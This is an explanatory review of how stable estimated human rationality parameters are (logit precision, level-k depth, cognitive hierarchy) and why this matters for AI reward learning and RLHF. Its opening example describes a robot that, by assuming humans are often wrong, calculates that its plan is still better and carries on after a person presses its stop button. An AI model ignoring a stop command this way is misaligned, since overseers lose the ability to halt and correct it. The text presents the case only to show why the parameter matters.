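# How stable are the estimated human rationality parameters that AI systems would rely on?

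## The two parameters and what it means for them to be stable

People make mistakes, so an AI system that infers what a person wants from their choices needs an assumption about how reliably the person picks the option that is better by their own standards. Economists and machine-learning researchers usually express this assumption as one number, the precision of the choices. When people act against or alongside each other, as bidders and drivers do, a second number describes how many steps ahead a person reasons about the others. Researchers have estimated both numbers in laboratories since the 1990s. An AI system that uses such an estimate relies on it remaining accurate when the task, the people or the stakes change.

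The number can determine what a system does. Suppose a robot estimates a 90% chance that carrying out its plan is better than stopping, and then a person presses the stop button. If the robot assumes that people press the right button 95% of the time, the chance that the plan is better drops to 32%, and the robot should stop. If it assumes that the same person is right only 62% of the time, the chance is still 85%, and a robot that follows the arithmetic carries on.

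### The logit choice rule

Most of this work turns reliability into a formula with the logit choice rule. A person chooses between options A and B, which have values $v_A$ and $v_B$ for that person. The probability of choosing A is

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{\lambda v_A}}{e^{\lambda v_A}+e^{\lambda v_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda (v_A-v_B)}}$$

The multiplier is the precision, which game theorists write as λ. Machine-learning researchers write it as β and often call it the "rationality" parameter. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to the exponential of precision times its value. Zero precision makes all options equally likely, and with very high precision the person almost always chooses the best one.

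If A is worth 1 more than B, the person chooses A 62% of the time at a precision of 0.5, 73% at 1, and 95% at 3. If A is worth 5 more than B, the person already chooses A 99% of the time at a precision of 1, so under this rule people make large mistakes less often than small ones.

The idea is older than its use in game theory. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to the psychologists Thurstone and Luce and to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. Their answers followed the difference in intensity but were somewhat random when the difference was small. Luce's simplest rule made the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the total value. That rule fails when payoffs can be negative, and adding the same constant to every payoff changes its predictions. Taking the exponential of each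 payoff before computing the shares fixes both problems.

Goeree and colleagues name two sources of the randomness. One is bounded rationality, where the person misjudges or slips. The other is anything that influences the person but that the observer cannot see, and economists more commonly take this second view. The difference matters a good deal for stability, because a tendency to slip might be a trait that a person carries from task to task. What an observer fails to see depends on the observer and the task as much as on the person, so there is no particular reason to expect it to stay constant.

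### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the value of an option depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. In a Nash equilibrium, every player gives the best reply to what the others actually do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced this best reply with a noisy one, usually logit. In the resulting quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players still have correct beliefs about the others' noisy play. As the noise shrinks, the prediction approaches a Nash equilibrium.

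An example adapted from Goeree and colleagues shows the difference. Two players each choose between two places. Place 1 pays 2 to a player who is alone there and 1 to a player who shares it. Place 2 always pays 0.5. Place 1 is better whatever the other player does, so in the Nash equilibrium both go there. Now suppose both players have a precision of 1. A player who was certain that the other would go to place 1 would see an advantage of 0.5 in going there too, and would do so 62% of the time. But the other player sometimes goes to place 2, which raises the expected value of place 1. In the equilibrium that allows for these errors, each player goes to place 1 with probability 0.69. The expected advantage of place 1 is then 2 − 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.81, which the logit rule turns back into a probability of 0.69. At a precision of 3, the equilibrium probability is 0.87.

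McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to experimental data by maximum likelihood, which finds the value of λ that makes the observed choices most probable. Many laboratory estimates of λ come from this procedure.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

QRE assumes that people have correct beliefs about how others will behave, but another group of models starts from the observation that these beliefs are often wrong. The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

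In a level-k model, reasoning starts from unstrategic play, called level-0. A level-0 player who picks at random between 0 and 100 picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects that average and says two-thirds of it, 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to say 33 and says 22, and a level-3 player says 15. A level-k player says 50 × (2/3)^k. The only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to say 0, which takes infinitely many steps to reach. Level-0 players may exist only in the level-1 player's beliefs about everyone else.

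Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 German marks, about $13. In the first round of the two-thirds sessions, the average guess was 36.73 and nobody guessed 0, the equilibrium. Almost half the guesses were near the level-1 or level-2 number, few fell between those two, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. Two thirds of 36.73 is about 24, so a level-2 guess would have done well and a guess of 0 would have done badly.

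Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the same idea at about the same time, using games in which two players each choose among three options. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, sorted people into types by their beliefs about the other players and their ability to find the best choice given those beliefs. People in their experiments played ten or twelve such games in a row without learning the results, which gives far more information about each person than a single guess does. In the earlier of their two studies, from 1994, they could assign 35 of 40 people to one type with at least 90% probability. Of those 35, eighteen were level 2, eight were level 1 and nine played the Nash equilibrium with some noise, according to the survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*.

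A level-2 player in these models believes that everybody else is at level 1, which is odd. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) let each player respond to a mix of all the lower levels. They assumed that the number of steps people take follows a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter, τ, is the average number of steps. At τ = 1.5, about 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. A two-step player knows that the ratio of zero-step to one-step players is 40 to 60, and ignores players who take two or more steps. This player expects an average of 40 in the guessing game and guesses 27, while a level-2 player in the level-k model guesses 22.

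Across 24 data sets from guessing games, the median estimate of τ was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 accounted for results from nearly 100 games of several kinds, and Camerer and colleagues suggested that 1.5 would give reliable predictions for many other games.

### How the two parameters differ

Precision measures noise in acting on beliefs, and the level measures the depth of reasoning behind those beliefs. Someone who says 33 in the guessing game may have calculated perfectly from the wrong belief that the others guess at random. Someone else may know exactly how the others will play and still choose a poor reply. Camerer and colleagues note that their own model keeps the assumption of best replies (except for the zero-step players) and drops the assumption of correct beliefs, while QRE keeps correct beliefs and drops best replies.

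Fitted models often contain both parameters. Level-k studies commonly let players at level 1 and above make logit errors, so the same person gets a level and a precision. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) extends the level-k approach to repeated games and uses a single error tolerance for a player's beliefs and the player's choice given those beliefs.

The people who built these models disagree about why players stop at level 1 or 2, and their explanations have different implications for whether a person's level is stable. Camerer and colleagues point to working memory, since each further step requires holding more in mind. A limit of that kind should stay with a person from one game to the next. Crawford and colleagues think people stop mainly because they believe the others will go no further, though they call the evidence inconclusive. If they are right, a person's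 level should change when they face different opponents. McKelvey and Palfrey, who introduced the precision parameter, suggested that rising precision could represent learning, which makes an estimate from beginners a poor guide to the same people later on.

### Three senses of stability

Individual stability means that a person's estimate, or their rank among other people, stays the same across tasks or over time. Population stability means that the group's average or distribution stays the same, even if individuals' estimates change. An estimate can also be called stable if it gives good predictions in a setting other than the one it was fitted in. The table uses invented figures for four people to show how much these kinds of stability can differ. The percentages are the share of correct choices when one option is worth 1 more than the other.

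| | Precision in task A | Correct in task A | Precision in task B | Correct in task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 2.5 | 92% |
| Person 2 | 1.0 | 73% | 2.0 | 88% |
| Person 3 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.0 | 73% |
| Person 4 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Group average | 1.5 | 79% | 1.5 | 79% |

All four people changed between the tasks, and their ranking reversed. A researcher who compared only the groups would still report perfect stability, because the average and the whole distribution are the same in both tasks. A system that measured person 4 in task A and then relied on that person's choices in task B would predict that 92% of them would be correct, but only 62% would be.

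The group average can also change while the ranking of people stays the same, as would happen if everyone's precision doubled from one task to the next. People's estimates in two tasks can therefore be highly correlated even if every estimate from the first task is wrong for the second.

Real data on levels show a weaker form of the pattern in the table. Crawford and colleagues found that the distribution of levels was fairly stable across the types of games studied, with most of the weight on levels 1 and 2, while individuals' levels correlated only weakly or moderately from one kind of game to another. The proposal to use τ = 1.5 everywhere concerns groups and new games, so it could be right even if every person's number of reasoning steps changed from one game to the next.

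A parameter can also stay steady while behaviour changes. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, guesses fell from round to round, but the most common depth of reasoning, counted in steps from the previous round's average, did not rise. She thought a simple rule of learning from experience explained the later rounds better than steps of reasoning did, so the steady depth may not mean much.

Prediction is the most practical of the three tests, but its result can differ from those of the other two. A forecast can fail even when the parameter is stable, because the model is wrong about something else, such as what level-0 players do. It can also succeed when the parameter changes, if the change has little effect on choices. Raising precision from 1 to 3 increases correct choices from 73% to 95% when the options differ by 1, but when they differ by 5, correct choices are above 99% at either precision.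 A parameter that varies in a regular way may also be as useful for prediction as a constant one, if the rule is known. Crawford and colleagues hoped that researchers might eventually predict how the parameters vary with the setting, and saw no reason to reject a theory merely because its parameters vary.

### Where AI work uses the numbers

AI researchers use these parameters for reward learning, for predicting what people will do, and as part of a system's objective. Reward learning means inferring what people want from their choices, demonstrations or ratings. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people typically compare a model's outputs. Researchers then train a second model on those comparisons to score outputs. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit RLHF with a decisive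 role in directing large language models toward human objectives. For prediction, *General Social Agents* (2025) uses level-k theory to build AI agents that imitate human players, fits them to one version of a simple money-request game and tests them on two others. The third use is rarer. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, compute an AI's objective from a model of human behaviour that can include bounded rationality.

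The kind of stability that matters depends on the use. An assistant that serves one person needs that person's parameter value to stay the same. A company that pools thousands of comparisons from hired raters can tolerate changes in individual raters if the pool as a whole stays the same, at least if the company needs only an average.

Reward learning has mostly treated precision (β) as a constant. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) describe earlier work as often leaving β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixing it at one value for every kind of feedback. They applied the logit rule to demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands, and argued for estimating β separately for each. For a stop command, the options are the moments at which a person could halt the robot. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by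 Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) still describe a fixed constant as typical. They instead have a language model judge whether each human choice looks biased, and move β towards 0 when it does and towards 1 when it does not. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets precision depend on the rater's context. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives every worker a separate β and learns it together with the rewards. The two are hard to separate because the data depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) faces the same problem in games, where a careful player with little at stake and a careless player with a lot at stake can behave identically.

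## Why an estimate depends on units, utilities and the model fitted

The logit rule multiplies precision by value, so choices reveal only their product. A person with a precision of 2 who values A at 1 more than B picks A 88% of the time, and so does a person with a precision of 1 who values A at 2 more than B. Doubling every value and halving the precision leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

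### Cents, dollars and payoff ranges

Suppose someone picks the larger of two prizes 73% of the time when the prizes differ by one dollar. λ is 1 if payoffs are measured in dollars, but 0.01 if they are measured in cents, because the difference is then 100. Both values describe the same choices. A researcher who applied the 1 to payoffs in cents would predict almost no mistakes, and one who applied the 0.01 to payoffs in dollars would predict nearly random choices.

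Bland and Turocy (2024) state formally in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* that λ has the units of one divided by utility. Comparing two published values of λ therefore requires converting them to a common scale.

The conversion can be less obvious than cents to dollars. Jack Ochs ran a version of matching pennies, a game in which the row player wins when the two choices match and the column player wins when they differ. The row player earned 4 points for one kind of match and 1 for the other, while the column player earned 1 point for either mismatch. Before fitting a single λ to both players, McKelvey and Palfrey multiplied the row player's payoffs by 0.28 and the column player's by 1.11. Their estimate of 1.86 for the first 16 rounds equals a λ of 0.52 for the row player and 2.07 for the column player in the original points, so whether the two players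 are equally precise depends on the units.

A common remedy is to set the utility of the lowest payoff to 0 and the highest to 1. On that scale, *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) compares a λ of 7.5 from its own matching-pennies experiment with 6.67 from a different matching-pennies game that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey studied in 2003. The two values are close, so the estimate looks stable.

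But dividing payoffs by their range builds in an assumption about stakes. If an experimenter multiplies all payoffs by ten and people choose exactly as before, λ per dollar falls to a tenth of its old value and λ per payoff range stays the same. If λ per dollar stays constant instead, people choose more accurately and λ per payoff range rises tenfold. Only experiments that multiply payoffs can show which measure, if either, stays constant.

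The estimate also depends on the estimation method, even when the game, the data and the units are fixed. One method computes the equilibrium for every λ and picks the λ whose equilibrium is closest to the observed play. A quicker method, popular for large games such as auctions, takes the opponents' observed choices as given, calculates what each option would have earned against them, and fits the logit rule to those earnings. Bland and Turocy applied both methods to the Ochs data.

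| Rounds | λ from the computed equilibria | λ from the observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | infinite | 0 |

In the last four rounds, row players chose "up" 46% of the time and column players chose "left" 29% of the time. The Nash equilibrium frequencies are 50% and 20%, and no other equilibrium on the model's curve fits better, so the first method gives an estimate of perfect precision. But given how the other side actually played, row and column players each chose their better option less than half the time, so the second method gives an estimate of zero precision. Four rounds are not much data, but Bland and Turocy show that the two methods can disagree in this way in this game however close play comes to the Nash equilibrium.

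### What a good fit can show

The general form of QRE adds a random error to the payoff of each option, and the player takes the option with the highest total. The logit rule follows from one particular distribution of errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if researchers may choose the distribution freely, QRE can reproduce any behaviour in any single game, as long as every option has some chance of being played. This remains true if the errors must be independent and average zero, or if they must all have the same distribution but may be correlated.

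Their proof is by construction. Suppose, for example, that A is worth 1 less than B, but people still pick A 90% of the time. If B has no error and A has an error of +1.2 with probability 90% and −10.8 with probability 10%, then A's error averages zero and A comes out ahead exactly 90% of the time. The logit rule cannot produce this behaviour at any positive precision.

A perfect fit in one game is therefore uninformative unless the researcher restricts the errors beforehand. One possible restriction is that the distribution of errors stays the same when the options' labels are swapped. Better options must then be chosen more often than worse ones, which excludes the example above. Independent logit errors restrict play further, by an amount that depends on the game. They may add very little in a symmetric game with two options per player, but in larger games a single λ has to fit many probabilities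 at once.

Haile and colleagues see more promise in comparing games, because QRE can be tested this way if the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change. When a player has the same options in two games, the options can be ranked by how much the expected payoff of each rose relative to the average. QRE then predicts that the combined probability of choosing the top option, the top two, the top three and so on will not fall. Another test removes some of a player's options. If the opponent's behaviour stays the same, QRE predicts that the player will not choose any remaining option less often. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed a version called regular QRE, which requires that players choose better options more often and that raising one option's expected payoff, with the others held constant, makes players choose it more often.

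In the logit model, if the distribution of errors stays the same, so does λ. The theory is therefore testable largely because it assumes a stable λ, and estimating a new λ for each treatment removes most of the test. Haile and colleagues found in 2007 that this was the usual practice. Where researchers had held the distribution fixed, the results were mixed. One value of λ worked for a game called the traveller's dilemma, but a formal test rejected a fixed distribution in auctions, and Camerer and colleagues reported that it predicted poorly across their games.

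Hoelzemann and colleagues carried out a test of this kind without assuming logit errors or a particular utility function. In Vienna, 100 students each played 200 rounds of matching pennies, in which one payoff for each player varied from round to round. When only the opponent's payoff changes, the opponent behaves differently, which changes the player's expected advantage from choosing one option over the other. The player's responses to these changes reveal the distribution of errors. If that distribution differs at another value of the player's own payoff, QRE is wrong.

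The data clearly rejected the logit form. Very small and very large errors were more common than it predicts, and moderate ones were rarer. People also overvalued the option at the top of the screen by about €3, or 6% of the largest reward. A logit model that fits only λ has no term for this kind of bias, so the bias distorts the estimate of λ.

The test rejected noisy best replies for 70% of participants when it assumed logit errors and utility equal to money, but for 30% when it allowed flexible errors and utility. In simulations by Hoelzemann and colleagues, the flexible test wrongly rejected 8% to 13% of players who did follow the model, so false alarms account for some of the 30% but probably not most of it. For the group as a whole, the test rejected QRE under every specification, but the flexible version still described behaviour well, capturing more than 90% of the achievable improvement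 over random guessing.

### One number for a mixed group

Most published estimates pool many people and fit one λ to all of them. Golman (2011) worked out the effect of this pooling when the people differ, in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*. Suppose Anna's precision, λ, is always 0.5 and Ben's is always 3. A researcher records only the pair's combined share of correct choices and fits a single λ to it.

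| Advantage of the better option | Anna correct | Ben correct | Pair correct | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 57% | 54% | 1.74 |
| 1 | 62% | 95% | 79% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 92% | over 99.9% | 96% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.57 |

The fitted λ falls by two thirds from the top row to the bottom, although neither person changed. When the options are nearly equal, it is close to 1.75, the average of the two true values. When one option is far better, Ben makes almost no mistakes, so nearly all the mistakes in the data are Anna's and the fitted λ approaches hers. Golman proved that the same happens in any mixed group of logit choosers who face two options, and that the single λ is always below the group's true average. With more than two options there are exceptions, but the fitted value was below the average in 93% of about 8,000 simulations.

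The drift can in principle be enormous. In an experiment from 1972, 90% of choices went to an option that always paid 1 more than the alternative, which gives a λ of 2.2. Golman showed that a group in which half the people have a λ of 1.39 and the other half a λ of 461 would also choose that option 90% of the time. If the payoffs were a hundredth as large, the fitted λ for that group would be 108. Nobody has reason to think that such a group exists, and Golman's conclusion that a single λ has "no predictive power across games" seems too strong for groups like Anna and Ben. A researcher who knows the spread of payoffs can at least predict the direction of the drift.

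An obvious remedy is to fit a distribution of λ instead of a single value. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, built a version of QRE in which players differ in skill, represented by λ, and know how it is distributed in the population. They tested it on 17 games, each played once by students at two Californian universities. When they fitted a single λ to each game, the estimates ranged from 0.03 to infinity, though 12 of the 17 were between 0.05 and 0.18. Payoffs in all the games were mostly two-digit numbers of points, so units explain little of this range. However, Rogers and colleagues warn that the same change in λ has more effect in a game with widely spread payoffs.

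Differences between people seem to explain only part of the variation in λ between games. Log-likelihood, a measure of fit in which values closer to zero are better, was −1134 with a separate λ for each game and −1192 with one λ for all of them. Fitting one distribution of λ to all the games, which lets people differ, gave −1183, recovering 9 of the 58 points lost by using a single λ. The sixteen extra parameters in the separate-λ fit would be expected to gain about 8 points by chance, which leaves about 40 unexplained. The distribution was a simple uniform one, and a better choice might recover more. Within any single game, the data could not distinguish a mixed group from one in which everyone has the same λ.

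### Beliefs, risk and other people's payoffs

If a model assumes that players have correct beliefs, it treats the effects of wrong beliefs as imprecision. Rogers and colleagues found that allowing for wrong beliefs mattered more than allowing for differences in skill. When they let players believe that everyone else was less skilled than themselves, the fit across all 17 games improved from −1192 to −1164. If everyone above the lowest level responds perfectly to such beliefs, this model becomes the cognitive hierarchy model. When researchers estimate only precision or only depth of reasoning, the estimate can therefore partly reflect the other.

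Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, measured beliefs directly. Their participants played matching-pennies games in which one of the row player's payoffs varied and the column player's stayed fixed. Participants estimated the probability of each choice by their opponent five times for each game, and never learned any results. A person's highest and lowest estimates for the same game were 21 to 24 percentage points apart on average. Column players also greatly overestimated how often row players would try for the large payoff.

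Friedman and Ward then calculated how people would have played if they had always given the best reply to their stated beliefs, and how they would have played with correct beliefs but their usual noise in choosing. For row players, removing the noise gave predictions that were off by 30 percentage points, and correcting the beliefs gave predictions off by 16. For column players, the figures were 13 and 23. A λ fitted to the column players under QRE would therefore reflect errors in their beliefs more than errors in acting on them, while the reverse is true of the row players. Both groups came from the same pool, and the experimenters assigned the roles at random.

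Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Someone who values money by its square root, with a precision of 5 on that scale, would choose a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12 about 93% of the time. An observer who counts expected dollars would see this person choose the worse option almost every time, and could do no better than set λ to 0. If the choice were between a certain $5 and a certain $4, the same person would choose the $5 about 77% of the time, and the observer would estimate λ at 1.2.

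Something like this happened in Friedman and Ward's data. At certain beliefs, row players mostly chose the option with the lower expected payoff, which was also more likely to pay something. Linear utility failed a statistical test for 37 of the 54 row players, and for 31 of those 37 the fitted utility curve flattened as payoffs rose. Using one such curve for everyone removed nearly all of these apparent mistakes. This is a little odd, because the payoffs were chances of winning a fixed prize, and risk aversion over money should not affect choices between such chances. Friedman and Ward suggest that people may have treated the points like money or simply wanted to win something.

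Concern for others has the same effect on λ. Under a model that counts only the giver's money, someone who regularly gives a stranger $2 out of $10 makes a $2 mistake every time. In a task that affects nobody else, the same person's choices may look very precise under that model.

### Where level-0 starts

A level has no units, but it is counted from a starting point that the researcher usually has to assume. In the two-thirds guessing game, a guess of 22 is level 2 if unstrategic players average 50, level 1 if they average 33, and level 3 if they average 75. The correct starting point is the average that the player expects from unstrategic opponents, which the researcher cannot infer from a single guess.

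In some games, researchers can't infer a player's level from a single choice even if they agree on how level-0 players behave. In Friedman and Ward's matching-pennies games, the predicted choices repeat as the level rises. If level-0 players choose at random and the row player's variable payoff is large, row players choose "up" at levels 1 and 2, "down" at levels 3 and 4, and "up" again at levels 5 and 6. A row player who chooses "up" could therefore be a shallow thinker or an extremely deep one. Friedman and Ward resolved this ambiguity only by assuming that people expect their opponents to be at level 1 or level 3.

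The average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy model, τ, can also change for reasons that have little to do with thinking. Across the 17 games that Rogers and colleagues studied, it ranged from 0 to 13.9. In one game where τ was 0, 63% of players chose the equilibrium option out of three. The model's steps never lead to that option, so the model fit best when it treated play as random. The τ of 0 is therefore a sign that the model fails in that game, and we can't infer from it whether people were thinking. Small changes in τ can also change the best reply for all players at a given level at once, which makes the estimates jump.

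### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Experimenters know the payoffs they set, but an AI system that learns what people want has to infer both their values and their mistakes from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how wants become actions, including any mistakes). For every possible reward, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour.

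Someone who always picks cake over salad may want cake and choose well, want salad and choose as badly as possible, or want neither and act out of habit. The logit rule gives the same choice probabilities for a cake lover with a precision of 3 and a salad lover with a precision of −3, because the product of precision and value is the same. Haile and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their theorem, that behaviour in a single game contains no information about the payoffs if the payoffs are unknown and the errors are unrestricted.

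Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is generally not the right one. "This person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do" is about as simple as an explanation can get, and a realistic account of human wants and biases is longer. They conclude that a learning system needs assumptions about people's wants or mistakes that it cannot get from behaviour. This result is for the worst case, with no limits on the planner. Assuming a logit rule with positive precision rules out the perverse salad lover and leaves mainly the problem of scale, but the estimate then depends on an assumption that the Vienna data rejected.

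*Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates rewards and precision together, and sets the scale by fixing the overall size of the rewards. Suppose two reward parameters are 3 and 4 and the precision is 2. If the squares of the parameters must add up to 1, the parameters become 0.6 and 0.8 and the precision becomes 10. The predictions stay the same because multiplying each parameter by the precision still gives 6 and 8. With this constraint and enough variation in the data, the method can recover both the rewards and the precision. But if the true rewards double, the normalised rewards stay at 0.6 and 0.8 and the estimated precision rises to 20, so a change in the stakes appears as a change in rationality.

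This is harmless for many purposes, since the scale of the rewards does not affect which option the system infers a person likes best. It matters when the system compares one person's gain with another's or with a cost in money. Relative precision is easier to learn than absolute precision. When the same rewards apply to two kinds of feedback from one person, the unknown scale cancels. For example, if precision times scale is 6 for one kind and 2 for the other, the person is three times as precise in the first. Two raters can be compared in the same way if they share a reward, but if they do not, a rater with unusual tastes will look careless.

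### Which differences are real

Researchers can remove some of the instability without new data on people by recalculating the estimates with the same units, estimation method and level-0 assumption. The drift in the fitted λ for Anna and Ben is also an artefact, but removing it requires data on individuals. If a model omits risk aversion, concern for others or wrong beliefs, its estimate of a person's precision may vary even though the precision is constant. Researchers have to measure the omitted factor to find out whether this has happened. Until they do, an AI system that applies the fitted number to a new task will mispredict people as badly as if their precision had changed.

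Differences in measurement do not explain all the variation in estimates. Rogers and colleagues used similar payoffs, the same participants and one estimation method across 17 games, but their models still fit worse when λ had to be the same in every game, even when the models included differences in skill or downward-looking beliefs. Friedman and Ward have cleaner evidence on depth of reasoning. They mixed matching-pennies games with games in which one player has an option that is better whatever the opponent does, and asked that player how likely the opponent was to anticipate it. Row players put the chance at 56% on average and column players at 33%. All of them had seen the same games and their roles had been assigned at random, so practice in one role of one game had changed how much reasoning people expected from others in a different game.

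## Experiments that follow the same people across games and tasks

If depth of reasoning is a trait, people should keep the same level from one game to the next, or at least the same rank relative to others. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested both ideas on 116 students at Ohio State University. Each student played ten games from two families without learning any results, and could go back and revise earlier choices.

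### Undercutting games and guessing games

Georganas and colleagues invented the four undercutting games to make levels easy to identify. In one of them, both players pick a number from 1 to 7. If the opponent's number is 4 or lower, a player wins $10 from the opponent by picking exactly one less. If the opponent's number is above 4, the player wins the $10 by picking 4. A level-1 player expects the opponent to pick at random and picks 4, which beats 5, 6 and 7. A level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and anyone who reasons further picks 1, the Nash equilibrium.

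The six guessing games came from earlier work by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford. In one, the first player guesses a number from 215 to 815 and tries to hit 1.4 times the opponent's guess. The opponent guesses from 0 to 650 and tries to hit 0.9 times the first player's guess. Each player earns up to $15, and earns less the further their guess is from their target. A level-1 first player expects the opponent to guess 325, the middle of the opponent's range, and so guesses 455. A level-2 first player guesses 649, a level-3 first player guesses 573, and the first player's Nash equilibrium guess is 815.

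Georganas and colleagues assigned each student the type (level 0 to 3, or Nash) that made their choices most probable, allowing for logit errors. This was easy in the undercutting games. In the guessing games, only 14% of guesses exactly matched the prediction for level 1, 2, 3 or Nash, so most assignments depended on the assumed errors, which favour level 1. A level-1 player has no firm idea what the opponent will do, so a poor guess lowers their expected payoff only slightly, and the logit rule therefore predicts a wide spread of guesses. Even purely random guesses would usually be classified as level 1.

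The table gives the chance that a student had the same level in two games. The last column shows the number of pairs of students whose ranking reversed between games, divided by the number whose ranking stayed the same. This ratio would be 1 if levels were random.

| Games compared | Same level | Expected by chance | Reversed rankings per preserved ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 0.29 |
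| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 0.89 |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% | 1.10 |

Levels were fairly stable in the undercutting games, where 39% of students had the same level in all four. In the guessing games, 6% had the same level in all six, and knowing a student's level in one game barely helped to predict it in another. Knowing a student's level in one family of games didn't help at all to predict it in the other. If anything, of two students, the one with the higher level in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to have the lower level in the guessing games.

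Many of the students may not have used step-by-step reasoning in the guessing games, so these results do not prove that their depth of reasoning changed. When Georganas and colleagues altered the payoffs of a guessing game so that some guesses were best whatever the opponent did, behaviour hardly changed and very few students chose those guesses. They suggest that people have many rules of thumb for games, and that step-by-step reasoning is one that only some games trigger. If so, much of the instability in the guessing games comes from assigning levels to people who weren't reasoning step by step.

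Training may matter as well. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave their players 19 screens of instructions and excluded anyone who failed a short test on working out best replies. When Georganas and colleagues analysed those data in the same way, a player's level in one game matched the level in another 41.9% of the time, compared with 32.3% expected by chance. The players were not randomly assigned to the two sets of instructions and came from different universities, so the cause of the difference between the studies is uncertain.

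Other evidence for stability also comes from games of a single type. Colin Camerer told Georganas and colleagues that people's average level in the first half of a series of 22 matrix games explained 37% of the variation in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6. Stahl and Wilson counted 35 of their 48 players as stable, but their standard was lenient. A player passed if the later choices implied at least a 15% probability that the player was the same type as before.

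If levels reflected ability, tests of reasoning should predict them. Before the games, the Ohio students took five short tests: some IQ questions, a memory test, three problems with a tempting wrong answer, a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and a bidding problem in which every positive bid loses money on average. No test predicted levels in both families of games. Students at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games did worse on the eyes test. Students at level 2 in the guessing games did better than level-3 and Nash players on the three problems with a tempting wrong answer, and no other test predicted levels in those games.

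That last result may have little to do with depth of reasoning. Most students were at level 1 in the guessing games, so level-2 players earned the most. Scores on the tempting problems also predicted earnings. Students who were good at finding profitable choices would have looked like level-2 players, whatever reasoning they used.

### Twenty games that reveal a change of level

The level estimated from a guessing game depends heavily on the assumed errors, so a better test would detect changes of level directly from people's choices. *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models* (Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test, in which 224 students at the University of Valencia played 20 games without learning any results. Every choice was a multiple of 10 from 110 to 200. The games were divided into five classes of four, and games within a class differed only in two payoff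 parameters, one for each player, each set to 20 or 80.

The traveller's dilemma shows how the test works. Both players make a claim and receive the lower of the two. The player with the lower claim also receives a bonus, and the player with the higher claim pays a penalty. Each player has their own parameter, which sets the size of their bonus or penalty.

A level-1 player expects the rival to claim at random, so the rival's parameter is irrelevant. The player's own parameter matters a great deal, because a large penalty makes it risky to claim more than the rival. A level-2 player expects the rival to play at level 1 and wants to claim 10 less than the rival, whether the bonus for doing so is 20 or 80. This player therefore needs to know the rival's parameter to predict the rival's claim, but can ignore their own.

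| Own parameter | Rival's parameter | Level-1 claim | Level-2 claim | Average actual claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 160–170 | 150–160 | 168 |
| 20 | 80 | 160–170 | 110 | 157 |
| 80 | 20 | 110 | 150–160 | 134 |
| 80 | 80 | 110 | 110 | 130 |

Level-3 players react only to their own parameter, like level-1 players, and level-4 players react only to the rival's, so nobody with a fixed level should react to both. The same is true in two other classes of game, one in which players set prices and one in which they choose how much effort to put into a joint task. The averages in the table moved a lot with the player's own parameter and a little with the rival's. A group of fixed level-1 and level-2 players could produce that pattern, and so could individuals who keep changing level.

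The individual choices support the second explanation. In an early draft, Cooper and colleagues counted a student as strongly consistent with level 1 if the student's choice moved in the predicted direction after both changes in the student's own parameter and did not move as level 2 predicts after either change in the rival's parameter. On average, 20% of students met this standard within a class, and 2% met the equivalent standard for level 2. Only one of the 224 students was strongly consistent with the same level in all three classes.

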